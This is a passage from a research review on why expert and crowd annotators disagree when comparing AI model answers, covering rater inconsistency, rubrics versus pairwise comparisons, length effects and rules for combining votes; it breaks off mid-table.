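Zhang and colleagues looked for causes by reading pairs of answers that had divided annotators. They found such disagreements in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after leaving out pairs where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Agreement, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for smaller disagreements, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

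Zhang and colleagues then sorted the causes into ten categories. A disagreement could have more than one cause, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
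| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Annotators disagree most often because of the answers' length and level of detail. These disagreements could come from different weights on completeness and conciseness, but the category describes how the answers differ, not why each annotator chose one. Someone might choose the longer answer because they value completeness, or because the shorter one left out a point they considered essential. Disagreements about technical complexity are similarly ambiguous, since annotators who value clarity equally may imagine readers with different backgrounds.

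Annotators who weigh the properties of an answer the same way can still disagree when a request is unclear. One HelpSteer2 request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described itself in character as a reliable, scalable server, while the other imitated the program's command line and waited for input. Both interpretations are reasonable, so annotators who prefer different answers may simply have understood the request differently.

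Taste is most obvious in creative writing. One MultiPref request was for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Two people could agree that both responses are accurate, complete and suitably absurd, yet prefer different ones. Researchers could add a property such as "humor" or "charm" to the list, but people would probably disagree about that score too.

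Errors played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be hard to detect and that people may disagree about how serious they are. The category therefore includes both cases where an annotator missed an error and cases where an annotator noticed it but considered it trivial. Missing an error is a mistake, but an annotator who considers it trivial may only have a different standard for accuracy or give accuracy less weight.

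The percentages are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 disagreements from each dataset. To check the categories, three of the researchers independently labeled 50 new disagreements from each, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. With samples of 50 to 100, a figure such as 38% has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 percentage points.

The percentages also come mostly from people who weren't experts on the questions. MultiPref's annotators came from the survey platform Prolific, and HelpSteer2's came from the data-labeling company Scale AI. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four annotators for each MultiPref pair were "experts", meaning they had a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. Zhang and colleagues don't report the causes of disagreement separately for the two groups.

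Most requests in both datasets came from everyday conversations with chatbots. Medical and legal questions rarely call for creative writing, so experts comparing answers to them should have less reason to disagree about taste. Errors may matter more, especially when spotting them takes specialist knowledge.

There is some direct evidence that experts overlook things. In a study by Hwang and colleagues, experts reviewed cases where they had disagreed with an automated judge about relevance, and they sometimes adopted the judge's assessment.

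Clinicians can also disagree over minor points. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), pairs of raters answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Adjudicators settled 143 cases in which the raters had disagreed or one had abstained.

| What the adjudicated cases involved | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable answers | 39.2% | 56 |
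| A clinically insignificant difference | 36.4% | 52 |
| A clinically significant difference | 8.4% | 12 |
| An ambiguous question or ambiguous evidence | 7.0% | 10 |
| One rater's abstention | 5.6% | 8 |
| Different levels of detail | 3.5% | 5 |

In three quarters of these cases, the raters' answers were interchangeable or differed in ways that didn't matter clinically. The raters were answering questions themselves, not comparing machine answers, so the percentages don't apply directly to such comparisons. But something similar probably happens when experts have to choose between two equally good machine answers.

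### Raters who contradict themselves

Occasion noise is the easiest kind to measure, because researchers only have to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated comparisons preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

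This fits the idea that close calls are less stable, but the groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance. People could also call a tie the second time, which counted as a change. Someone who chose at random but called ties at the study's overall rate of about 18% would repeat an earlier preference only about 41% of the time, so the 58.6% is further from random than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

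A simple model shows how much disagreement inconsistency could cause. Suppose each person has a settled preference for every pair of answers but chooses the other answer 20% of the time. A person who judges a pair twice will give the same verdict if they follow their preference both times or depart from it both times, which happens on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Two people with identical preferences would also agree on 68% of pairs.

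Experts typically agree on about 70% of pairs. How much of their disagreement reflects different settled preferences depends heavily on how consistently each expert follows their own. If departures from those preferences are independent and equally likely on every pair, the model gives the share of pairs on which two experts' settled preferences must differ to produce 70% agreement.

| How often an expert repeats a verdict | Pairs on which settled preferences differ |
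|---|---|
| 70% | 0% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 100% | 30% |

The disagreement could come entirely from experts being inconsistent with themselves, or entirely from lasting differences in their weights, standards or taste. It probably comes from both, but neither Jafari and colleagues nor HealthBench had anyone judge the same answer twice.

The available evidence from experts comes from tasks other than judging machine answers. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For cases of atypia, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained variation in their data, but they have no repeat judgments to test this. Biopsies with atypia are unusually hard to diagnose, so physicians may be more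 consistent when they judge ordinary medical answers.

Reviewers seem to be more consistent when they can check answers against written guidelines. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers rated chatbots' advice on back pain that spreads down the leg. Depending on the chatbot, kappa ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 for each reviewer's agreement with their own ratings and from 0.54 to 0.85 for agreement between the two reviewers. For five of the six chatbots, both reviewers agreed with themselves more than with each other. This suggests some lasting differences between them as well as some inconsistency, but each chatbot answered only nine questions, so the estimates are very uncertain.

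General annotators can be far less consistent when an answer gives them little to judge. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 683 pairs of ratings in which an annotator scored two nearly identical exchanges, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points.

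Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators had no real preference and gave a score only because the task required one. That is plausible for a greeting, but an expert comparing two treatment plans has much more to base a preference on. The expert might still have no settled preference when the plans are about equally good.

Inconsistent annotators can also give systematically higher or lower scores than consistent ones, rather than just noisier scores. In PluriHarms, a dataset of human ratings of how harmful requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show that inconsistency lowers ratings, since people who consider fewer requests harmful may also differ in other ways.

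Repeated ratings can't detect every problem. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, even if everyone else takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Rater C would probably have done well on a repeat test for boundaries. Even someone who gave 2s at random to 92% of responses would give the same score twice at least 85% of the time. The interviewers found out what Rater C's 2s meant by asking what a response had to do to earn a higher score.

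## Asking for one verdict or a score for each property

Researchers can ask an expert which of two answers is better overall, ask for a score on each property, or supply a rubric and ask which of its criteria each answer meets. In each format, someone has to decide how much each property counts, but that person isn't always the expert.

### Who does the weighing

An expert who gives an overall verdict weighs the properties privately. Maria and Tom agreed on the scores for two answers but weighted completeness and conciseness differently. If asked for an overall verdict, Maria would report only "A" and Tom only "B".

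If researchers asked them for a score for each property instead, the disagreement would disappear from the data, but someone would still have to combine the scores to choose a winner. A plain average gives B 7 points and A 6.5, so researchers who used it would side with Tom, perhaps without noticing they had made a choice.

A rubric sets how much each criterion counts toward an overall score. In HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the sum of all the positive points.

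Suppose someone asks about taking ibuprofen for back pain, and a physician writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a safe maximum dose | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about kidney disease and blood thinners | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests other ways to relieve the pain | 3 | Yes | No |
| Includes material the person doesn't need | −4 | Yes | No |

Answer A earns 11 of 15 points (73%) and B earns 12 (80%). If the physician had set the penalty at −2, A would have won with 13 points (87%). Maria and Tom could agree on every "yes" and "no" in the table and still disagree about the penalty, but under the rubric, the physician who wrote it makes that decision.

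Authors also set weights by choosing what to list. Splitting the warning into two criteria, one for kidney disease and one for blood thinners, would double its weight if each were worth 5 points. Anything not listed has a weight of zero, even if every expert notices it.

Giving every criterion the same number of points doesn't avoid the problem, because it ignores differences in how serious errors are. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases that scores each case on 30 yes-or-no criteria worth one point apiece.

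The benchmark also gives an answer no credit until it meets 10 criteria, and then more credit for each additional one. The researchers based this threshold on physicians' answers to 285 of the cases. Those answers met 10.2 criteria on average, but the median was 9, so at least half of them would earn nothing. The people who wrote the criteria evidently wanted more in an answer than physicians usually write, and a physician who kept an answer short on purpose would score badly.

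Unlike an overall verdict, a rubric has weights that anyone can see and change. If a hospital thinks the ibuprofen rubric penalizes extra material too heavily, it can recalculate the scores without asking the experts to read the answers again.

### Lawyers who used both formats

The most direct comparison of rubrics and overall verdicts comes from law. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience to judge answers to 30 tasks, such as drafting a reply brief or revising an indemnification clause. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

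The researchers needed a standard independent of both formats, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt named six properties (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set them all to the same level.

For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each of three levels and either scored them all with a rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, which had 2 to 26 criteria each. The lawyers alternated between formats from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task.

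| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the lawyers' combined judgments put the three levels in the intended order and −1 when they reverse it. The gap between the formats is much larger on this measure than on individual judgments because combining many verdicts removes much of the noise. The lawyers compared each pair of levels about 17 times on each task. If each verdict independently has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, a majority of 17 will match it about 93% of the time.

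Averaging rubric scores helped much less. The averages put two levels in the intended order on 53% to 60% of tasks, depending on which levels were compared, and these rates are statistically indistinguishable from chance.

One reason is that the criteria rarely separated the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared two answers from different levels on a single criterion, both received the same points about three quarters of the time. The criteria also covered the six properties unevenly. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched at least one of the properties, but most of those were about completeness. Rubrics that separated answers more often and covered the properties more evenly might have given better results.

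The rubrics' penalties had a large effect when GPT-5.4 applied them in place of the lawyers. Better answers earned more positive points on average, but they also lost more points to penalties.

| Intended level | Positive points | Deductions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The "excellent" answers therefore finished last. Halving every penalty would have put the average totals in the intended order. But removing the penalties made little difference to the lawyers' own scores, so penalties don't explain why the lawyers did poorly with rubrics.

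It isn't clear which format produced more agreement. In the comparisons, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, but the lawyers usually read different versions of the answers. Two lawyers favored the same level 55.3% of the time, about the 55.7% expected if each independently chose the higher level 66.9% of the time. The lawyers therefore showed no sign of agreeing on which tasks the lower level handled better.

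Rubric scores had a reliability of 0.442 on 206 answers that more than one lawyer had scored. More than one lawyer judged only three of the comparisons, too few to calculate their reliability.

### How much of the advantage was length

An "excellent" answer typically had twice as many words as an "intermediate" one, and the longer answer was from the higher level in 99.3% of the comparisons. A lawyer who always chose the longer answer would therefore have seemed almost perfectly accurate.

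To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The researchers kept the excellent answer in each pair but replaced the weaker one with a new version, which was longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the original had been shorter. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer only 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original pairs.

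A simple model splits the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a part associated with everything else, Q. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L but leaves Q alone:

70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0 percentage points. About two thirds of the lawyers' preference for excellent answers was therefore associated with length, though the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

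The model predicts that the lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were equally long, which is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. But they suggest that much of the comparisons' advantage could disappear if length no longer indicated quality.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased toward long answers. Completeness was one of the six properties, and a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions. The new versions may also have improved in substance as they got longer. Still, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as choosing the longer answer may explain some of the lawyers' speed.

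Lawyers with four to seven years of practice matched the intended order in 74% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more matched it in only 56%. The most senior group had just seven people, so the difference may be due to chance. But perhaps senior lawyers cared less about length, or had a different idea of good legal work from the one in the prompt.

### When properties conflict

The prompt raised or lowered all six properties together, so the lawyers rarely had to choose between, say, a thorough answer and a precise one. That made the intended order a reasonable standard but left out the harder pairs, in which each answer is better at something.

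Yang and colleagues tested mixed answers, but with GPT-5.4 as the only judge. They numbered the three levels 1 to 3 and generated answers whose six properties averaged either 1.5 or 2.5. Across 1,500 pairs, GPT-5.4 preferred the answer with the higher average 58% of the time in comparisons and 45% with rubrics.

The average gives all six properties equal weight, so "correct" here means agreeing with that weighting. A lawyer who cares most about precision could reasonably prefer an answer with a lower average. The experiment therefore can't show which format handles conflicts between properties better. A test with lawyers would have the same problem unless the researchers first knew each lawyer's weights.

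### Whole answers and single sentences

Researchers who ask about properties also have to decide how much text the expert should judge at once. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions. A third of the answers came from physicians and the rest from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. For each answer, three physicians rated whether it was correct, whether it was relevant and whether it communicated risks. Sometimes they rated the whole answer, and sometimes up to six of its sentences one at a time.

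| Property | Kappa for whole answers | Kappa for single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on the property. A physician can often check a factual claim by reading one sentence, but whether that sentence is relevant may depend on the rest of the answer. Whether an answer communicates risks is hard to judge with either method, because the physician has to notice what the answer leaves out. The improvement for this property is also uncertain, since kappa was only 0.27 when the researchers instead counted an answer as adequate if at least one sentence mentioned a risk.

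The drop for relevance is large, but the gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks. The researchers used a version of kappa that ignores how often each label was used, and the physicians considered almost every sentence correct, with average scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. A kappa of 0.90 here means about 93% agreement, but two physicians who each randomly marked 97% of sentences correct would agree about 94% of the time. An ordinary kappa might therefore show little agreement beyond chance.

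Rating each sentence separately also changed which answers looked best. When the physicians rated whole answers, those written by other physicians averaged 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's. When they rated sentence by sentence, the physician-written answers scored 0.99 and GPT-4's 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had marked the physician-written answers down for being short.

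That is plausible, but an answer can also mislead by omission even when each sentence is true. A rater who considers an incomplete answer incorrect would lower its overall score but not the scores for its sentences. The two methods may have measured slightly different things under the same name.

Rating individual sentences took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Rating three sentences instead of six would cut the time roughly in half, and the two sets of results correlated above 0.8. Using three is reasonable when researchers want an average score for a system, but riskier when one dangerous sentence matters, because the sample may miss it.

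### Properties with no better direction

Researchers can sometimes measure a property without deciding whether more of it is better. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProofRank, a benchmark for language models' proofs on 382 competition problems. It compares two models' proofs only when both are correct, so a short but wrong proof can't win on conciseness.

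ProofRank measures how concise a proof is, how little calculation it needs and how easy its ideas are to follow. It also measures how varied a model's proofs are and how well the model can use a requested technique. The last is the only property for which Petrov and colleagues say a higher score is always better. An expert may want the shortest argument, while a student may need the steps that an expert would skip. Each reader can choose a model using the properties they care about, so the researchers don't have to decide how much each one matters.

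People may disagree about a property even when they judge it separately. In one study, three of the researchers and an outside annotator with olympiad-level experience compared pairs of proofs on five properties. Two people judged each of 62 pairs, and it counted as half agreement when only one of them called a tie.

| Property | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Insightfulness | 85.1% |
| Amount of calculation | 84.8% |
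| Elegance | 83.0% |
| Ease of following the ideas | 80.7% |
| Conciseness | 58.2% |

People disagreed far more about conciseness than about elegance. Chance alone would produce at least 50% agreement on this scale, so they barely agreed about conciseness.

The annotators disagreed about conciseness because proofs can be wordy in different ways. In one pair, the first proof introduced three names for essentially the same quantity, and the second contained filler such as "All solutions hold perfectly without error". The annotators disagreed about which was more verbose, although both found the second more elegant. Even when asked about conciseness alone, they had to weigh different kinds of wordiness against each other, and they weighed them differently.

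Petrov and colleagues dealt with this by defining conciseness. They have a language model shorten each proof as much as possible without changing the argument, then divide the original word count by the new one. The proof with the lower ratio is more concise, unless the two ratios are within 10% of each other. This measure matched the human judgments 59.9% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. It gives a repeatable answer, but people still often disagree about which proof is more concise.

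The researchers first tried rating each property from 0 to 5, but gave up because the ratings were too noisy. Scoring also worked less well for automated judges. A judge that scored proofs one at a time agreed with people about 66% of the time on the amount of calculation and on how easy the ideas were to follow, while a judge that compared two proofs agreed 82% to 85% of the time. Researchers who want to know about properties can therefore ask which of two answers is more complete, then which is clearer, instead of asking for scores.

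### Telling experts who the answer is for

When a question leaves out who is asking and why, researchers can supply this information in the instructions. For example, they might ask which answer about ibuprofen is better for a 70-year-old on blood thinners who is deciding whether to take a pill tonight, instead of just asking which is better.

Adding missing information to a case resolves a disagreement if the experts had pictured different patients but would have agreed about either one. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this could help, but they didn't test it. Even if it removed all the extra disagreement they found in cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, physicians judging a single criterion would still disagree on about one case in eight.

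Other instructions end a disagreement by dictating the answer. If researchers tell experts to prefer the shorter of two safe answers, Maria and Tom will agree more often, but only because Maria now applies something close to Tom's weights. This is reasonable for a company that has already decided its chatbot should be brief, but the agreement doesn't show that experts consider brief answers better, and the company shouldn't claim it does.

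The two kinds of instruction overlap in practice. Telling experts that the reader is a busy emergency doctor describes the reader, but it also suggests that conciseness should count for more, and each expert still has to decide how much more. Detailed priorities don't guarantee agreement either. The experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues had them and still disagreed.

Researchers could test how much the imagined reader matters by having the same experts judge the same pairs of answers twice, once for a patient and once for a doctor. If experts who disagreed under vague instructions agree when told who the reader is, they had probably been picturing different readers. If they still disagree, it is more likely that they weigh the properties differently, apply different standards or judge inconsistently.

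An expert may also misjudge what a given reader needs. A mathematician, for example, can easily overestimate how much a beginner will follow. Petrov and colleagues propose running separate comparisons with school students, undergraduates, teachers and research mathematicians, which would replace the experts' guesses about these readers with the readers' own judgments. This makes sense for clarity and level of detail, but less so for accuracy, which beginners often can't judge.

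### Choosing a format

Overall comparisons are a good choice for ranking systems because they are quick and researchers can combine many of them. Researchers should check how often the longer answer wins and, if possible, reverse the lengths in some pairs. The time saved depends on the number of answers. At the speeds of the lawyers in JudgmentBench, comparing every pair among three answers takes about 6 minutes, while scoring all three with a rubric takes about 14. With six answers there are 15 pairs, and both methods take about 28 minutes. Researchers can shorten the comparisons by skipping some pairs, and scoring also requires someone to write the rubric.

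Rubrics are more useful than a single verdict when developers need to know what to fix, or when an answer must meet definite requirements, such as giving a safe dose. Researchers who use a rubric should publish the points assigned to each property and report whether the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. If it does, the result depends partly on the choice of weights.

Experts can check an answer's factual accuracy sentence by sentence, as long as someone also looks for omissions. They can judge relevance better from the whole answer. When readers want different things, researchers can report a score for each property and leave out the total.

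To learn why experts disagree, researchers need the same people to judge each answer's properties and give an overall verdict on it. JudgmentBench didn't collect this paired data. Some of the experts should give their overall verdict first, in case the questions about properties influence it.

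## Combining the judgments of experts who disagree

When two physicians prefer answer A and a third prefers B, researchers have to decide what to record. They can go with the majority, average the physicians' scores, have them talk until they agree, ask a senior colleague to decide, or keep all three verdicts. The right choice depends on why the physicians disagreed, which researchers often don't know.

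### Majority vote

The classic argument for majority vote is the jury theorem, which Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, it applies when a question has a correct answer and each voter, judging independently, is more likely than not to get it right. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each expert is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three experts is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time.

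By the same theorem, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose answer B recommends a harmful dose but is otherwise the better answer. Each physician has a 30% chance of noticing the dose, and those who miss it choose B. A panel of three then rejects B by majority vote 22% of the time, and a panel of nine does so 10% of the time.

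Researchers who worry about such errors can let any one physician veto an answer. At least one of the three would notice the dose 66% of the time. This rule also causes more false alarms. If each physician wrongly objects to 10% of safe answers, the panel would reject 27% of safe answers.

When experts disagree because they weigh criteria differently, there is no correct verdict for the majority to find. Suppose 60% of the experts in a field weigh completeness and conciseness as Maria does and 40% as Tom does. On a pair where Maria and Tom disagree, a random panel of three sides with Tom 35% of the time and a panel of nine 27% of the time. A very large panel would side with Maria on nearly every such pair, but only because more experts share her priorities.

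Majority vote also has a defense that doesn't assume a correct answer exists. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when there are two options, it is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. That is a good reason to use it when researchers need a verdict and no expert has a better claim to decide than the others.

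A majority label doesn't show whether the vote was 3 to 0 or 2 to 1, and a model trained on such labels can't learn the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined labels from HelpSteer2. It predicted an average gap of 1.22 points between answers that had divided the annotators, not far below the 1.57 points for answers they had agreed on.

### Averaging scores and adding raters

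Averaging works well when experts share a standard and their scores scatter around it at random, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of a single rater:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three psychiatrists scored mental health responses for Jafari and colleagues, and the ICC of a single rater was 0.269 across all eight properties. Averaging the three raters' scores raises it to (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525. By the same formula, it would take nine raters to reach 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues count as excellent. For the boundaries property alone, where the single-rater ICC was 0.087, it would take 32.

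The formula assumes that the additional psychiatrists would resemble the first three, who are too few to show how much psychiatrists vary. Even if they did, a reliable average may not be useful. An ICC of 0.768 means that a second panel of nine would produce similar averages, but those averages may not match any psychiatrist's standard. Suppose half of all psychiatrists give a response a 2 on boundaries because the AI never identifies itself as one, and the other half give it a 4. Large panels will consistently average about 3, even though no psychiatrist gave that score.

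Averaging gives the raters unequal influence. Rater C gave nearly every response a 2 on boundaries. This lowers almost all the averages by a similar amount but hardly affects the ranking, which depends mostly on Raters A and B. Rater C would matter much more if the researchers set a pass mark. If it were 3.5, a response that got a 4 and a 3 from Raters A and B would pass on their scores alone, but Rater C's 2 would lower the average to 3 and the response would fail.

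Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring the reliability of each property first and averaging the ratings only where reliability is adequate. That is sensible, but none of the eight properties reached "good" reliability (0.60) on their scale, even when all three psychiatrists' ratings were averaged. The most reliable was active listening, at 0.556.

### Discussion and adjudication

Discussion helps most when one expert has noticed something the others missed. In the harmful-dose example, a majority of three physicians notices the dose 22% of the time, but at least one notices it 66% of the time. If that physician can convince the others, discussion triples the number of dangerous answers the panel catches. Discussion can also reveal that two experts had pictured different patients.

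Discussion can also produce agreement without improving judgment. If two junior physicians always defer to a senior one who is right 70% of the time, the panel is also right 70% of the time. A majority vote of three physicians who judge independently, each with the same 70% accuracy, would be right 78% of the time.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that agreement reached through prolonged discussion may reflect conformity instead of professional judgment, and that settling the disagreements would require someone to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. They didn't test this, since the psychiatrists never discussed their final scores with one another. The argument is also stronger for disagreements that are partly about values, such as whether a chatbot must keep reminding users that it is an AI, than for those that aren't,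 such as whether it has recommended a harmful dose.

Some indirect evidence comes from the follow-up in which Hwang and colleagues had experts review their disagreements with an automated judge. The experts saw the judge's reasons and switched to its view more often when they knew the topic less well. They may have recognized their mistakes or deferred to a confident explanation because they were unsure. Without an independent check on who was right, the results fit both explanations.

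A better test would use disagreements where the correct verdict is known. Researchers could insert errors into some answers, then have experts vote privately, discuss the answers and vote privately again. If discussion improves judgment, experts should move toward the correct verdict even when most of the group started out wrong. If it mainly produces conformity, they should move toward the view of the majority or the most senior member, even when that view is wrong.

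Adjudication by a senior expert is quicker, but it assumes either that the senior expert is more likely to be right or that they have the authority to set priorities for everyone else. Experience doesn't guarantee accuracy: in JudgmentBench, the most senior lawyers matched the intended order less often than lawyers with four to seven years of practice, though there were only seven of them. Adjudicators who see only the disputed cases also can't correct errors the whole panel made.

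When experts disagree about weights, the adjudicator has more influence than the number of adjudicated cases suggests. Suppose Maria and Tom judge every pair, and a senior colleague with Maria's weights settles the 24% on which they disagree. The adjudicator sides with Maria every time, so the final label is her verdict on every pair.

Researchers can also leave out disputed items. HelpSteer2's original release excluded highly disputed pairs and contained about 10,000 pairs, compared with the 12,000 that Zhang and colleagues studied. Dropping disputes removes some errors, but it also makes the test easier. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which experts agreed, the correlation between the experts' ranking of six systems and an automated judge's ranking rose from 0.40 to 0.60. Six systems form only 15 pairs, so the two rankings agreed on the order of only one or two more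 pairs. Still, reporting only the 0.60 would give too favorable a picture of the judge.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Majority votes can conflict even if no expert makes a mistake. Suppose three experts each compare two answers on three properties, then choose the answer that is better on at least two.

| | Completeness | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | A | A | B | A |
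| Expert 2 | A | B | A | A |
| Expert 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | A | B | B | A |

Researchers who asked for overall verdicts would report that A won 2 to 1, while those who asked about each property would report that B won on two of the three, accuracy and clarity. The results conflict because an overall verdict doesn't show how close the choice was. Experts 1 and 2 narrowly prefer A, while Expert 3 prefers B on every property, and five of the nine property judgments favor B. Different weights aren't the cause, since all three experts weight the properties equally.

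If all nine judgments were coin flips, the two methods would pick different winners in 72 of the 512 possible patterns, or 14%. The figure should be lower when experts mostly agree about the properties.

This is a mild form of Ostrogorski's paradox. In the full paradox, the option that wins the overall vote loses on every issue. *The Ostrogorski Paradox* (Kelly, 1989) shows that the full version needs more than three voters and gives an example with five. Applied to answers, the example has three experts who each prefer A on a different two of the three properties, and two experts who prefer B on all three. A wins the overall vote 3 to 2, but B wins on each property 3 to 2.

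The full Ostrogorski paradox is rare. If each judgment were a coin flip, five experts comparing two answers on three properties would produce it about 0.4% of the time. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* gives a probability below 2% for large electorates voting on three issues.

A related problem can arise when developers let experts vote on one feature at a time, such as whether answers should be long or short, use lists or paragraphs, and include a disclaimer. A majority of the same experts might prefer a chatbot with the opposite features to one with all three winning features. In simulations with random preferences, Kelly found this reversal in 1.5% of cases with five voters and 3.6% with 21.

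Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, prove that the reversal can't happen if the majorities average at least three quarters across the issues. A version of the rule holds when voters weight the issues differently, as long as the majorities take those weights into account. Developers therefore need not worry much about combining features that large majorities of experts want. If the votes were mostly close, such as 3 to 2, they should ask the experts about the finished combination.

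Different weights cause another problem when there are three or more answers. Suppose three experts agree on all of these scores:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Clarity | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Expert 1 gives completeness a weight of 0.6 and the other properties 0.2 each, so A scores 7.2, B scores 6.0 and C scores 4.8. Expert 2 gives accuracy the 0.6 weight and ranks the answers B, C, A. Expert 3 gives it to clarity and ranks them C, A, B.

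Experts 1 and 3 prefer A to B, Experts 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and Experts 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer beats one of the others 2 to 1 and loses to the other, so the majority has no favorite. The result would depend on the order of the comparisons. If researchers compared A with B first and then put the winner against C, C would win. If they started with B and C, A would win.

Condorcet discovered these cycles too. If three experts ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) would form a cycle. A different voting rule can avoid cycles but will have some other defect, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies five conditions that all seem reasonable. Amartya Sen, another economist, concluded that rankings alone don't contain enough information, and that groups also need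 to know how much better each option is. In this example, the experts' scores provide that information and give a sensible result: each answer's scores add up to 18, so the answers are tied.

### How reward models combine votes

Developers who train a reward model on verdicts from many raters are using a voting rule, even if they didn't mean to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled verdicts ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, the share of comparisons it would win against randomly chosen answers, as judged by randomly chosen raters.

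The model gives each answer a single score, and its inputs don't include who cast each vote. Fitting it adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If every answer appears in the same number of comparisons, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score, no matter which answers it beat.

Suppose five experts compare a long answer, a medium one and a very short one. Three care most about completeness and rank the answers long, medium, short. The other two dislike long answers but think the short one leaves out too much, so they rank the answers medium, short, long.

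| | Votes against long | Votes against medium | Votes against short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
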